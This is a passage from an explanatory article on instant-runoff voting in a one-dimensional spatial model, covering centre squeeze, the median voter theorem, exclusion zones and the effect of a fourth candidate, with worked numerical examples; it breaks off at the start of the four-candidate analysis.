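# Instant-runoff voting on a left–right line: when the centre candidate is eliminated, and what a fourth and a weak fifth candidate change

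## How does instant-runoff voting work when voters and candidates stand on a line?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from several candidates, whom each voter ranks. Officials count the first preferences, remove the candidate who has the fewest, pass those ballots to the next candidate marked on each, and count again, until one candidate remains. Americans mostly call the method ranked-choice voting, Australians preferential voting, the British the alternative vote, and academic writers sometimes the Hare method. Australia elected its House of Representatives by first-past-the-post until 1918, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Method of voting*, and has used preferential voting since. In the United States, Maine and Alaska use IRV for statewide elections, and a number of cities use it for local ones. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*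 (Percival, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alaskans voted down a repeal of IRV for the second time in two years, by 53.5 to 46.5 per cent in the unofficial count.

Instant-runoff voting counts a voter's second preference only after their first choice has been eliminated. A centre candidate whom most voters find acceptable, and who would beat every rival one to one, can therefore be eliminated early for lack of first preferences. Advocates nonetheless often expect the rule to favour moderates, since candidates have a reason to seek second and third preferences from their rivals' supporters. Whether the centre candidate is eliminated early depends on how many candidates there are, where they stand and how voters are spread around them. Theorists study this by placing voters and candidates on a single left–right line.

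### The elimination rule

The Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting* sets out the procedure in law. A candidate ranked first on more than half of all ballots wins at once. Otherwise the count goes in rounds, and in each round every ballot counts as one vote for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If more than two candidates are left, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated and a new round begins. If two are left, the one with more votes wins. A tie for last place is decided by lot. In many descriptions the count stops as soon as someone holds a majority of the remaining ballots. The winner is the same, because a candidate with more than half the votes can never be in last place.

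*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) gives an example with 19 voters. Six rank the candidates A, B, C; eight rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. C has the fewest first preferences, with 5 to A's 6 and B's 8, and is eliminated. Four of C's ballots move to A and one to B, so A wins by 10 to 9.

B would have won that election under plurality, or first-past-the-post, which elects whoever gets the most votes in a single count, even without a majority. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022) point out in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* that plurality is equivalent to IRV with only one name on each ballot. Candidates are still eliminated one by one, but no ballot has a second choice to move to.

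Many real ballots rank more than one candidate but not all of them. A ballot that does not rank every candidate is called truncated. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) use "bullet vote" only for a ballot that names a single candidate. Once every candidate on a ballot has been eliminated, the ballot is exhausted and is not counted in later rounds. Australian voters must number every candidate for the House of Representatives, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Preferential voting*. American voters may rank as few candidates as they like, and Maine's law lets officials cap the number of rankings at five or more.

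### Reading vote shares off the line

In the one-dimensional Euclidean model, every voter and candidate has a position on a line, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, use the interval from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. They treat the electorate as a continuous mass, so a candidate's vote share is the fraction of voters nearer to that candidate than to any other.

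The midpoints between neighbouring candidates are enough to find each candidate's share, because voters prefer whichever of the two is on their side of the midpoint. One of their examples has four candidates: A at 0.20, B at 0.30, C at 0.40 and D at 0.85. The midpoints are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.625. If voters are spread evenly over the interval, A gets those from 0 to 0.25, or 25 per cent. B gets those from 0.25 to 0.35, C those from 0.35 to 0.625, and D the rest.

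| Candidate | Position | First count (%) | After B drops out (%) | After A drops out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 25 | 30 | – |
| B | 0.30 | 10 | – | – |
| C | 0.40 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 62.5 |
| D | 0.85 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Plurality elects D, while the other three candidates split 62.5 per cent of the vote. IRV eliminates B first. The border between A and C is then at 0.30, so B's voters split evenly between them, raising A to 30 per cent and C to 32.5. A is now last and is eliminated. All of A's votes pass to C, who beats D by 62.5 per cent to 37.5.

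When voters are spread evenly, a candidate with neighbours on both sides gets a share of first preferences equal to half the distance between those neighbours (Mohsin 2026, *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*). B's share is therefore (0.40 − 0.20)/2, or 10 per cent. It would be the same if B stood at 0.22 or 0.38, though some of B's voters would be different. When voters are spread unevenly, a candidate's share is still the proportion of voters between the candidate's midpoints with each neighbour, but moving within the gap between the neighbours can change it.

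### Where an eliminated candidate's votes go

B's supporters stood between 0.25 and 0.35. The new border between A and C falls inside that stretch, so voters to the left of it moved to A, those to the right moved to C, and none moved to D. Wherever the candidates stand on the line, an eliminated candidate's votes can go only to the nearest remaining candidate on each side. If voters are evenly spread and the eliminated candidate has a neighbour on each side, the closer neighbour gets more of the votes. A candidate at the end of the field has only one neighbour, who gets all the votes, as C did when A was eliminated.

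The word "remaining" matters because A and C became neighbours only when B was eliminated. D led the first count but gained nothing in the next two rounds, because C stood between D and the eliminated candidates. Candidates on a line can add to their first count only when someone next to them drops out, so much of what happens with four and five candidates depends on who is next to whom at each elimination. In their work on ballot length, Tomlinson and colleagues use the same fact to rule out some of the more erratic outcomes that unrestricted rankings allow. The first candidate eliminated can pass votes to at most two others, and so cannot lift three past the plurality leader at once.

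### The Condorcet winner and the median voter

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats each of the others in a one-to-one majority vote. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who found that some elections have no such winner. In McCune and Wilson's example with 19 voters, A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 13 to 6, so no candidate beats both of the others.

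When voters and candidates stand on a line, the median voter's favourite candidate beats every rival head-to-head and is therefore the Condorcet winner. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948 for a committee with an odd number of members. *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces a passage in which the members may live scattered over the country like the electors of a constituency. Black wrote mostly about motions put to a vote, but Foley and Maskin (2025) give the proof for candidates. Voters are arranged from left to right by their favourite candidate, and M is the favourite of the voter in the middle, the median voter. Voters whose favourite is M or someone to M's left all prefer M to any rival on M's right, because the rival lies beyond M in the same direction. They include the median voter and everyone to that voter's left, so they are more than half.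 The same argument applies in reverse to a rival on M's left. With an even number of voters, the two in the middle may have different favourites, who can then tie, but this hardly matters in a large electorate.

If voters rank strictly by distance, the candidate nearer to the median voter wins any one-to-one contest, as Miller (2014) sets out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. In the worked example, the median voter stands at 0.5. C is 0.10 away, B 0.20, A 0.30 and D 0.35. So C is the Condorcet winner, and D, the plurality winner, would lose to each of the other three one to one, even to A by 52.5 to 47.5. IRV cannot elect D, because the final round is itself a one-to-one contest. McCune and Wilson note that, ties aside, IRV never elects a candidate who loses every one-to-one contest, however many candidates stand.

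The Condorcet winner has no similar protection. C narrowly survived both eliminations, leading A by 27.5 to 25 and then by 32.5 to 30. Tomlinson and colleagues also keep the four candidates in place and change the distribution of voters. C wins under both plurality and IRV when voters are concentrated around the middle, but when they are concentrated towards the two ends, plurality elects D and IRV elects A. If the two ends have equal numbers of voters, the median voter is still at 0.5 and C would still beat every other candidate one to one, but C now has too few first preferences to reach the final round. Voting theorists call this centre squeeze.

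### What the line leaves out

Black's proof never used distances. It works under the weaker assumption that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a best point on the line and likes candidates less the further they lie from it on either side. This assumption sets no rule for comparing a candidate on the left of that point with one on the right. Voters have to agree on the order of the candidates, but *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) notes that they may differ over how far apart the candidates are. No voter may skip a candidate, for instance by ranking B first, D second and C third.

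The two assumptions differ fairly little in the worked example. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, of which eight are single-peaked in the order A, B, C, D. Seven of those eight are possible when voters rank by distance from the positions above. The missing one is B, C, D, A, because anyone who likes B best stands between 0.25 and 0.35, where D is farther away than A. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, place Euclidean preferences on a line as the most restrictive of the assumptions they survey. The neighbour rule for transfers and the median voter theorem need only single-peaked rankings. Both hold in every round of the count, because rankings stay single-peaked when a candidate is eliminated. The midpoint shares and the exact split of a transfer also require distances.

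The model has a more serious problem when candidates also differ on a second issue that cuts across the first. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's result does not extend to more than one dimension, so majorities can again form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For partisan American elections, one line may still be a fair approximation. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, the candidates from left to right were the Democrat Mary Peltola and the Republicans Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. By Foley and Maskin's count, Palin supporters who ranked Peltola above Begich cast 2 per cent of the ballots, and Peltola supporters who ranked Palin above Begich cast 2.5 per cent. Both groups conflict with the line because they ranked the centre candidate last. The line fits somewhat less well than these figures suggest,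 since a substantial number of voters named only one candidate, and their ballots cannot show such a conflict.

Candidates also differ in quality. Economists call this valence and usually add it to a voter's utility as a separate term beside policy, as in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024). The neighbour rule can fail when the difference in quality is large enough. A's supporters may prefer a high-quality C to a low-quality B, even though B stands closer to them, and their votes then go to C if A is eliminated.

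The basic model assumes that voters know every candidate's position and rank all the candidates. McCune and colleagues relax both assumptions in simulations and find that this affects how IRV compares with rules that always elect the Condorcet winner. The worked count illustrates why incomplete rankings can matter. Suppose that A's original supporters, a quarter of the electorate, rank only A. When A is eliminated, C receives only the 5 points that A had gained from B, the other 25 are exhausted, and C and D tie in the final round at 37.5 per cent each.

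## When is the centre candidate eliminated in a three-way race?

On a line from 0 to 1, candidate L stands at 0.20, C at 0.50 and R at 0.78. If voters are evenly spread, the midpoints between neighbouring candidates are 0.35 and 0.64, so L gets 35 per cent of first preferences, C 29 and R 36. C stands at the median voter's position and would beat L by 65 to 35 and R by 64 to 36, but has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated first. The border between L and R then falls at 0.49. Of C's 29 points, 14 pass to L and 15 to R. R wins with 51 per cent, although 49 per cent of voters ranked R last and none ranked C last.

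### Counting the voters between the midpoints

The same reasoning works for voters with any distribution. Let F(x) be the share of voters to the left of a point x, and call the midpoints a = (L + C)/2 and b = (C + R)/2. L's share is then F(a), C's is F(b) − F(a), and R's is 1 − F(b). Ties aside, IRV eliminates C first when

F(b) − F(a) < F(a) and F(b) − F(a) < 1 − F(b).

In words, fewer voters stand between the two midpoints than on either side of them.

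The distance from a to b is (R − L)/2 wherever C stands, so moving C shifts C's territory left or right without changing its width. If voters are evenly spread, C gets 29 per cent anywhere between 0.20 and 0.78. If voters have a single central peak, C does best when the territory lies over the peak. If they cluster towards the two ends, C may gain first preferences by leaving the centre.

If C is the Condorcet winner, C's first-preference share sometimes determines whether C is eliminated first. C cannot be last of three with more than a third of the vote. If C has less than a quarter, both flank candidates must have more than a quarter, because neither has half the vote, so C is last. Between a quarter and a third, the result depends on how evenly the flank candidates divide the rest. *The center squeeze effect*, from the Center for Election Science, a group that promotes approval voting,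 gives an example with a conservative on 35 per cent, a liberal on 33 and a centrist on 32. The centrist would beat the conservative by 65 to 35 and the liberal by 67 to 33, but is eliminated first, and the liberal then wins by 55 to 45. If the flank candidates had split 40 to 28, the smaller one would have been eliminated and the centrist would have won.

So C can sometimes avoid elimination by taking votes from one rival, even when C's own total cannot rise. In the opening example, suppose C moves from 0.50 to 0.37. C still has 29 per cent, but L drops to 28.5 and R rises to 42.5. L is eliminated, all of L's votes pass to C, and C beats R by 57.5 to 42.5. C loses from any position between 0.38 and 0.64, including the median voter's, and wins from just outside that range.

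The centre candidate cannot always avoid elimination by changing position. In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz (2023) spread voters evenly from −1 to 1 and place L at −0.4 and R at 0.5. The centre candidate gets 22.5 per cent of the vote anywhere between them. L gets at least 30 per cent, since everyone to the left of −0.4 is nearer to L, and R gets at least 25 per cent for the same reason, so the centre candidate is eliminated at the first count.

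### When the middle candidate is not the Condorcet winner

A candidate who stands between two others is not always the Condorcet winner. If voters are again evenly spread and L is at 0.45, C at 0.60 and R at 0.80, the first-count shares are 52.5, 17.5 and 30 per cent. C finishes last, but the median voter prefers L, who has a majority at the first count and would beat either rival one to one. This is not a centre squeeze, because the rule elects the Condorcet winner.

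On a left–right line, if the median voter ranks a flank candidate first, so does everyone on that candidate's side of the median voter, and together they are a majority. So if nobody has a majority of first preferences in a three-way race, the middle candidate must be the Condorcet winner, and eliminating that candidate first is a squeeze. "Middle" here means the middle of the voters taking part. Electowiki's *Center squeeze*, a page on a voting-methods wiki, gives the example of an internal Libertarian Party election, where the centre is that of libertarian opinion and may be far from the country's.

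Real ballots never fit a line perfectly, so the majority test is a guide, and checking a result requires the full rankings. McCune and colleagues give an invented example with 480 voters, in which A has 180 first preferences, B 170 and C 130. Fifty voters name only one candidate, and 60 rank C last, which no voter on a line with C in the middle would do. C would still beat A head-to-head by 250 to 220, and B by a larger margin. IRV eliminates C and elects B by 240 to 230, whereas plurality would have elected A. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) use complete ballot records to identify two American elections, Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in 2022, in which the Condorcet winner came last of the final three.

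Even after a squeeze, the winner of a three-way race on a line beats at least one rival one-to-one, because IRV never elects a candidate who loses every one-to-one contest. McCune and Wilson also prove that, with complete rankings, the winner cannot be the candidate with the most last places. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so the flank candidate with the most last places is ranked last by a majority and would lose the final round.

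Atkinson and Ganz show case by case that, in a balanced electorate with the same three candidates, the IRV winner is never further from the median voter than the plurality winner. If the centre candidate leads the first count, both rules elect the centre candidate. If a flank candidate leads, plurality elects that candidate, while IRV elects either the centre candidate or the flank candidate nearer to the median voter. In the opening example, both rules elect R.

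### How close the flank candidates must stand

Suppose that voters are spread symmetrically, C stands at the median, and L and R stand at an equal distance d on either side. L and R then get equal shares of the vote, so C is eliminated first if C gets less than a third. C's voters are those within d/2 of the median, an interval of width d. C is therefore eliminated first when d is smaller than the width of the interval that holds the middle third of voters.

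For voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, that stretch is 1/3 wide. C is squeezed if the flank candidates stand between 1/6 and 5/6, as L and R did in the opening example. (The same two points appear in the theory of exclusion zones, which concerns how extreme a winner can be.) For a normal (bell-curve) distribution, the middle third of voters lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the median, so the threshold for d is about 0.86 standard deviations.

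The table also includes one of the polarised electorates that McCune and Wilson use, an equal mix of two normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Distances in the table are in standard deviations of the whole electorate.

| Voters | C is squeezed if d is below | Voters beyond each flank candidate at that distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, one central peak | 0.86 | 19.5 |
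| Evenly spread | 1.15 | 16.7 |
| Two separate peaks | 1.40 | 6.4 |

The first row shows that a squeeze does not require a polarised electorate. Its voters are normally distributed, with most of them near the centre, and the flank candidates are 0.8 standard deviations out. Each flank candidate is more moderate than about two in five of the voters on their own side. C gets 31 per cent to their 34.5 each and is eliminated first. In an electorate like this, C does better when the flank candidates are less moderate. If they moved out to one standard deviation, C would get 38 per cent and win.

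The exact threshold depends on how voters judge distance. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the results for evenly spread voters hold for any distribution of voters if people rank candidates by how many other voters stand between them and each candidate. Then C, at the median, is eliminated when the two flank candidates are equally far from C and each has more than a sixth of the electorate on their outer side.

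The political scientist Samuel Merrill described this effect in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984). He simulated elections under several rules, including IRV, which he called the Hare system. In a passage that Electowiki reproduces, he wrote that a centrist "squeezed by surrounding opponents" may get few first-place votes and be eliminated under Hare. A year later he was calling this the "squeeze effect". It lowers Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which a rule elects that candidate, when the candidates' "relative dispersion" is low, meaning that they are bunched together compared with the voters. Merrill thought the effect was particularly strong for plurality, runoffs and Hare, because candidates need first-place votes in a large field under all three.

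Chamberlin and Cohen's 1978 simulations showed this pattern before it had a name. In a table of the results reprinted by Accurate Democracy, Hare does worst when candidates are bunched. Reform groups such as the Center for Election Science now use the fuller phrase "center squeeze". *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation* (Merrill, 1985) suggests that many rules would also have low Condorcet efficiency in a polarised society.

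### What polarisation adds

When fewer voters are near the centre, the middle third of the electorate covers a wider stretch of the line, and flank candidates can squeeze C from farther away. In the two-peaked electorate in the table, they can squeeze C even when only about 6 per cent of voters are more extreme than each of them. If more than a third of voters are in the leftmost quarter of the line from 0 to 1 and more than a third are in the rightmost, even flank candidates at 0 and 1 squeeze a candidate at the median.

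That holds the candidates fixed while the voters move, but a polarised electorate probably also produces more extreme candidates, who leave more room in the middle. Atkinson and Ganz built a model that includes both effects. Half the voters are to the left of 0 and half to the right, and C always stands at 0, the median. L is a voter picked at random from the left half, and R is picked the same way from the right half. If C survives the first count, C wins. Otherwise the flank candidate nearer to 0 wins.

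A voter on the right never prefers L to C, so that voter's first preference is C or R, with the border at R/2. If f is the density of right-hand voters by distance from 0, and F(x) is the share of them within distance x, C's expected share of their first preferences is

∫ f(x) F(x/2) dx,

taken over all positions x at which R might stand. The electorate comes into this formula twice, through f as the pool that supplies the candidate and through F as the people who vote.

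With voters spread evenly from −1 to 1, C receives a quarter of first preferences on average. Across the possible positions of L and R, C survives the first count with a probability of exactly one third. With normally distributed voters, C survives a little under half the time. C is often eliminated in this model even without polarisation, because candidates picked at random from the electorate are frequently close to the centre.

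Atkinson and Ganz then make the evenly spread electorate more extreme in two ways. On the left, they move half of the voters between −0.5 and 0 to between −1 and −0.5. Three-quarters of left-hand voters are now beyond −0.5, where nobody puts C first because the border with L is at most halfway to −1. If the voters who moved are evenly spread over their new stretch, C's expected share of the left-hand vote falls from 25 to about 16 per cent. On the right, they move half of the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 to between 0.75 and 1. None of these voters would have put C first anyway, but R is now likely to stand farther out, so C's expected share of the right-hand vote rises slightly, to between 26 and 27 per cent.

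C can therefore do worse when the most extreme voters become more moderate. Losing voters near the centre hurts C. Atkinson and Ganz find the same when the whole electorate changes. Multiplying everyone's distance from the median by the same number spreads voters and candidates out together and leaves C's expected share unchanged. If everyone also moves a fixed distance away from the median, a gap opens around C and C's expected share falls.

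The main illustration uses a normal distribution on each side of 0, cut off at 0, with its peak at a distance μ from 0. At μ = 0 this is an ordinary bell curve, and C wins a little under half the time. At μ = 2 the electorate has two well-separated peaks, and C wins only about one time in ten. As μ grows, the nearer of L and R also stands farther from the median voter, so C is most likely to lose when the alternatives are most extreme. Once polarisation is severe enough, adding C to a contest between L and R makes no difference to the result.

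If only the right-hand voters become more extreme in this way, C loses first preferences to R, while L's first-preference total stays the same. C is eliminated more often, but R gains little because L is usually nearer to the median voter and wins the final round. L also needs fewer votes to finish ahead of C, so candidates further to the left can win. Atkinson and Ganz conclude that IRV may favour Democrats if the Republican electorate is more polarised than the Democratic one.

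How much of this applies to the United States depends on whether its political centre has emptied. Atkinson and Ganz cite Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Republicans more conservative than the median Democrat rose from 64 per cent in 1994 to 95 per cent in 2017. This is weak evidence for an empty centre, because the share would also rise if conservative Democrats became Republicans without changing their views, which would leave as many voters near the median as before. Atkinson and Ganz also cite estimates of individual voters' positions that do have two separate peaks.

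The distribution of voters also depends on which survey question is used to place them on the line. McCune and colleagues compare two ways of placing respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. Placing them by how strongly they identify with a party typically gives two peaks with few people in between. Placing them by how liberal or conservative they call themselves tends to give three peaks, the middle one made up of people who describe themselves as "middle of the road".

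## How extreme can the winner be?

In a centre squeeze, IRV elects a flank candidate, but if voters are evenly spread, that candidate can stand only so far out. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that if any candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6 on the line from 0 to 1, the winner stands there too, however many candidates there are and wherever the others stand. They call such a range an exclusion zone.

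### Why the last candidate in the zone survives

IRV eliminates one candidate at a time, so a candidate outside the zone could win only if X, the only candidate left inside it, finished last in some round.

Suppose X still has rivals on both sides. With evenly spread voters, X's share is half the distance between the nearest rival on the left and the nearest on the right. One is to the left of 1/6 and the other to the right of 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart and X has more than a third of the vote. At least three candidates remain, so the last-placed candidate has less than a third, and X survives the round. The same reasoning applies to each round until X has rivals on one side only. They are all farther from the median voter than X is, so X has a majority and wins.

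No narrower symmetric range gives this guarantee. For the range from 0.20 to 0.80, a counterexample has candidates at 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82. Their shares are 34, 32 and 34 per cent, so IRV eliminates the only candidate inside the range and elects one of the other two. The same happens whenever the two outer candidates are equally far from the centre and strictly between 1/6 and 5/6, so every narrower symmetric range has a similar counterexample.

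Wider symmetric ranges are also exclusion zones, because X's rivals are then even farther apart. So if nobody stands between 1/6 and 5/6, IRV elects the candidate closest to the middle. For example, if that candidate stands at 0.10, nobody else stands between 0.10 and 0.90, and because that range is an exclusion zone, the candidate at 0.10 wins.

With evenly spread voters, a squeeze can therefore happen only inside the zone. If the median candidate stands outside it, so does every other candidate, and the median candidate wins. If the median candidate stands inside it and loses, the winner is inside it too.

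The zone is wide, however, covering two thirds of the electorate, and a winner near 1/6 has only about a sixth of voters further to the left. If flank candidates just inside 1/6 and 5/6 squeeze out a candidate at 1/2, the winner would have lost to that candidate head-to-head by almost 67 to 33. Adding more centrists does not narrow the range. Birmpas, Habibi and colleagues (2026), in *A Tractability Boundary for Exclusion Zones in Instant-Runoff Voting*, point out that the guarantee covers only whether the winner stands in the zone, not which candidate there wins.

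### When voters are not evenly spread

The same argument works for other symmetric distributions, as long as X always keeps more than a third of the vote. X is worst off when there are rivals just outside both ends of the zone. For a zone from c to 1 − c, the condition is therefore that

F((x + 1 − c)/2) − F((x + c)/2) > 1/3

for every position x between c and 1/2, where F is again the share of voters to the left of a point. Positions to the right of 1/2 follow by symmetry. X's territory has a fixed width, so X is weakest wherever it covers the fewest voters.

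If voters become denser towards the centre, X is weakest at the edge of the zone. With X at c, the territory runs from c to 1/2. It holds at least a third of voters if no more than a sixth are to the left of c. The zone therefore runs from the 1/6 quantile (the point with a sixth of voters to its left) to the 5/6 quantile.

For a normal distribution, this puts the winner within 0.97 standard deviations of the median voter if any candidate stands that close. The exact limit may be a little tighter, because Tomlinson and colleagues' proof that their zone is the smallest possible covers only evenly spread voters. It can't be below the squeeze threshold of 0.86 standard deviations.

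If voters become sparser towards the centre, X is weakest at 1/2, where its territory runs from 1/4 + c/2 to 3/4 − c/2. This territory contains more than a third of voters if fewer than a third are to the left of 1/4 + c/2. The zone can therefore start at c = 2(q − 1/4), where q is the point with a third of voters to its left. As voters move outwards, q moves towards 1/4 and the zone widens until it covers the whole line and guarantees nothing.

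When more than a third of voters are left of 1/4 and as many are right of 3/4, the effect reverses. Let c now be 2q, which is less than 1/2. The last remaining candidate between 0 and c keeps every voter up to c/2, a third of the electorate, even when standing at 0 with a rival just beyond c. The same is true, in mirror image, of the last remaining candidate between 1 − c and 1. If both ranges have a candidate, IRV eliminates everyone in the middle before it eliminates the last candidate in either range.

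The table applies these formulas to electorates whose voters are spread evenly within each quarter of the line. Only the split of voters between the outer and inner quarters changes from one electorate to the next.

| Voters in each outer quarter (%) | Where the winner must stand | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Between 0.21 and 0.79 | Someone stands there |
| 25 | Between 0.17 and 0.83 | Someone stands there |
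| 30 | Between 0.08 and 0.92 | Someone stands there |
| 40 | Outside 0.42 to 0.58 | Someone stands on each side of that range |
| 45 | Outside 0.37 to 0.63 | Someone stands on each side of that range |

The reversal starts at the exact centre and spreads outwards. With 40 per cent of voters in each outer quarter, it prevents only candidates in the middle sixth of the line from winning, so a candidate at 0.40 can still win.

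In a plain-language account of the work, Tomlinson and colleagues call this degree of polarisation "genuinely extreme" and doubt that modern democracies reach it, noting that more than a third of Americans identify as moderate. That share matters because, in a symmetric electorate, the reversal can happen only if the middle half of the line holds less than a third of voters. But the argument assumes that people who call themselves moderate are in the middle half. One of the models that McCune and colleagues compare places voters by party identification instead, which puts much of the electorate near the two ends.

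### Why plurality has no such limit

Suppose voters are spread evenly and candidates at 0.10, 0.80 and 0.88 get 45, 39 and 16 per cent of first preferences. Plurality elects the candidate at 0.10, outside the range from 1/6 to 5/6, although the candidate at 0.80 stands inside it. IRV eliminates the candidate at 0.88, whose votes all pass to the one at 0.80, who wins by 55 to 45. The proof for IRV depends on these transfers, which can only add to a remaining candidate's share and which plurality does not have.

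Three candidates are enough for plurality to elect someone outside any given symmetric range in this way. With more candidates, plurality can elect someone at almost any position. Tomlinson and colleagues show this by placing a candidate anywhere except the two ends of the line, then adding rivals elsewhere until each has a smaller vote share than that candidate. This works for any continuous distribution with some voters everywhere on the line. Even with 99 per cent of voters on the far left, a far-right candidate can win under plurality if enough candidates split the left's vote.

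If voters are symmetrically distributed, every symmetric range around the median, however narrow, is an exclusion zone under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner.

### Where the winner stands when candidates are random

An exclusion zone limits how extreme the winner can be. To find where winners usually stand, Tomlinson and colleagues placed three candidates at random on the line, with evenly spread voters, and derived the exact distribution of the winner's position. Each set of three positions is a point in a cube. For a given left–right order and order of elimination, a particular candidate wins when the positions satisfy certain linear inequalities, which define a flat-faced solid inside the cube. Slicing through these solids at a fixed position gives the probability that a candidate standing there wins. The number of solids grows very quickly with the number of candidates,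 and they simulated larger fields.

The IRV winner's distribution has a single peak at the centre. A winner is twice as likely as a random candidate to be close to 1/2, equally likely to be close to 1/4, and a third as likely to be close to 1/6. The likelihood falls to zero towards the ends of the line. The plurality winner's distribution also peaks at the centre when there are only three candidates, but is flatter. A plurality winner is about two thirds as likely as a random candidate to be close to 1/6, double the figure for IRV.

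With three random candidates, the variance of the winner's position is 25/864 (about 0.029) under IRV and 23/540 (about 0.043) under plurality, which is 1.47 times as large. If the candidate closest to the median voter always won, as under a Condorcet rule, the variance would be 1/40 (0.025). IRV therefore closes a little over three quarters of the gap between plurality and a Condorcet rule, even though it sometimes rejects the median candidate.

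An IRV winner can stand outside the range from 1/6 to 5/6 only if every candidate does. A random candidate stands outside it with probability 1/3, so the probability that all k random candidates do is (1/3)^k. That is 1 in 27 for three candidates, 1 in 243 for five and 1 in 59,049 for ten. Under plurality with three candidates, the winner stands outside the range about 11 per cent of the time, three times as often as under IRV.

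Adding candidates makes plurality worse in this respect, because as the field grows, the winner becomes equally likely to stand anywhere on the line. Tomlinson and colleagues prove this by joining the two ends of the line to form a circle. No position on a circle is special, so the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. Cutting the circle open again changes only the shares of the two candidates next to the cut, and in a large field neither is likely to win. By their formula, the winner gets about 3 per cent of the vote when there are 100 candidates.

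These probabilities assume that candidates choose their positions at random, which real candidates do not. If parties nominate from their own wings, the chance that everyone stands outside the zone could be much higher than (1/3)^k. The exclusion zone does not depend on how candidates choose their positions.

### More than one dimension

The proof relies on X having at most two neighbours, as it does on a line. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) examines elections where voters care about two or more issues, and shows that the guarantee fails when voters are spread evenly over a square. The only exclusion zone is then the whole square, which is trivial because the winner must stand somewhere in it.

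They prove this by showing that any exclusion zone must include the whole square. The zone must contain the centre, because a candidate there beats any single rival. If a candidate from the zone runs in an election that someone else can win, that winner's position must also be in the zone. Four elections are then enough to show that the zone contains a corner. The table gives one such sequence, with each position written as a pair of coordinates from 0 to 1. In every row, the candidate in the first column has the smallest share and is eliminated first.

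| Candidate known to be in the zone | Rivals | Candidate's share (%) | Possible winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.9) | 16 | (0.5, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) | 30 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.18), (0, 0.82) | 32 | (0, 0.82) |
| (0, 0.82) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 32 | (0, 0) |

A candidate at a corner loses to or ties with any single rival, so if the zone contains a corner, it must contain every other position too. The second dimension lets four rivals surround the centre candidate, as in the first election, where the centre candidate gets 16 per cent of the vote.

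All four elections produce a tie between the remaining rivals, and this definition requires an exclusion zone to hold however ties are broken. Birmpas and colleagues instead use a fixed tie-breaking rule, and show that the choice can matter in very small electorates. Exact ties hardly ever occur in large electorates.

The result also holds for rectangles and for boxes with any larger number of dimensions, whether voters measure distance in a straight line or add up the differences on each issue (city-block distance). With two issues, having one moderate on the ballot no longer guarantees that extremists lose. This does not mean that extreme candidates often win. The corner candidate in the last row never faces the centre candidate from the first, and the proof does not show how common such line-ups are.

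An exclusion zone can exist in two dimensions if the space is irregular enough. Tomlinson and colleagues construct a long, thin strip with a large triangle of voters at one end and a smaller triangle at the other. On the first issue, voters are polarised between the two ends. On the second, they are mostly moderate, but the two camps lean in opposite directions. The large triangle has an area of 2 out of a total of 3.3, so it holds about 61 per cent of voters. The zone covers everything except part of the smaller camp's end. By city-block distance, all voters in the large triangle prefer any candidate inside the zone to any candidate outside it. When only one candidate inside the zone remains, that candidate therefore has a majority and wins.

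This zone has little to do with moderation, since it keeps out candidates at the far end of the smaller camp but includes the most extreme positions in the larger one. The construction does not seem to work with straight-line distance, and nobody has yet found a connected space of two or more dimensions in which IRV has an exclusion zone under that measure.

Tomlinson and colleagues also studied friendship networks from 56 middle schools in New Jersey, assuming that students prefer candidates who are fewer friendships away. In 23 schools, the only exclusion zone was the whole network. The other 33 probably had smaller, approximate zones, meaning that the winner came from the zone in at least 99 per cent of random elections with a candidate there. These zones covered 95 per cent of students on average, so they usually ruled out only a few on the fringe of the network.

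## What does a fourth candidate change?

With three candidates on a line, a centre candidate who leads the first count always wins under IRV. A fourth candidate adds a round, in which rivals can overtake the leader as votes transfer. Grofman and Feld (2004) proved in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)* that IRV still elects the median candidate whenever plurality does, provided that preferences are single-peaked, voters rank candidates sincerely and at most four candidates stand.

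They say the median candidate is at least as likely to win under IRV as under plurality, but their proof doesn't use probabilities. It compares the two rules on the same ballots, so the result holds however often each kind of election occurs.

### Four cases

Grofman and Feld set aside elections in which a candidate has a majority of first preferences, because both rules elect that candidate. In every other election, the median candidate has rivals on both sides. As in a three-way race, a median candidate with rivals on only one side would have a majority.

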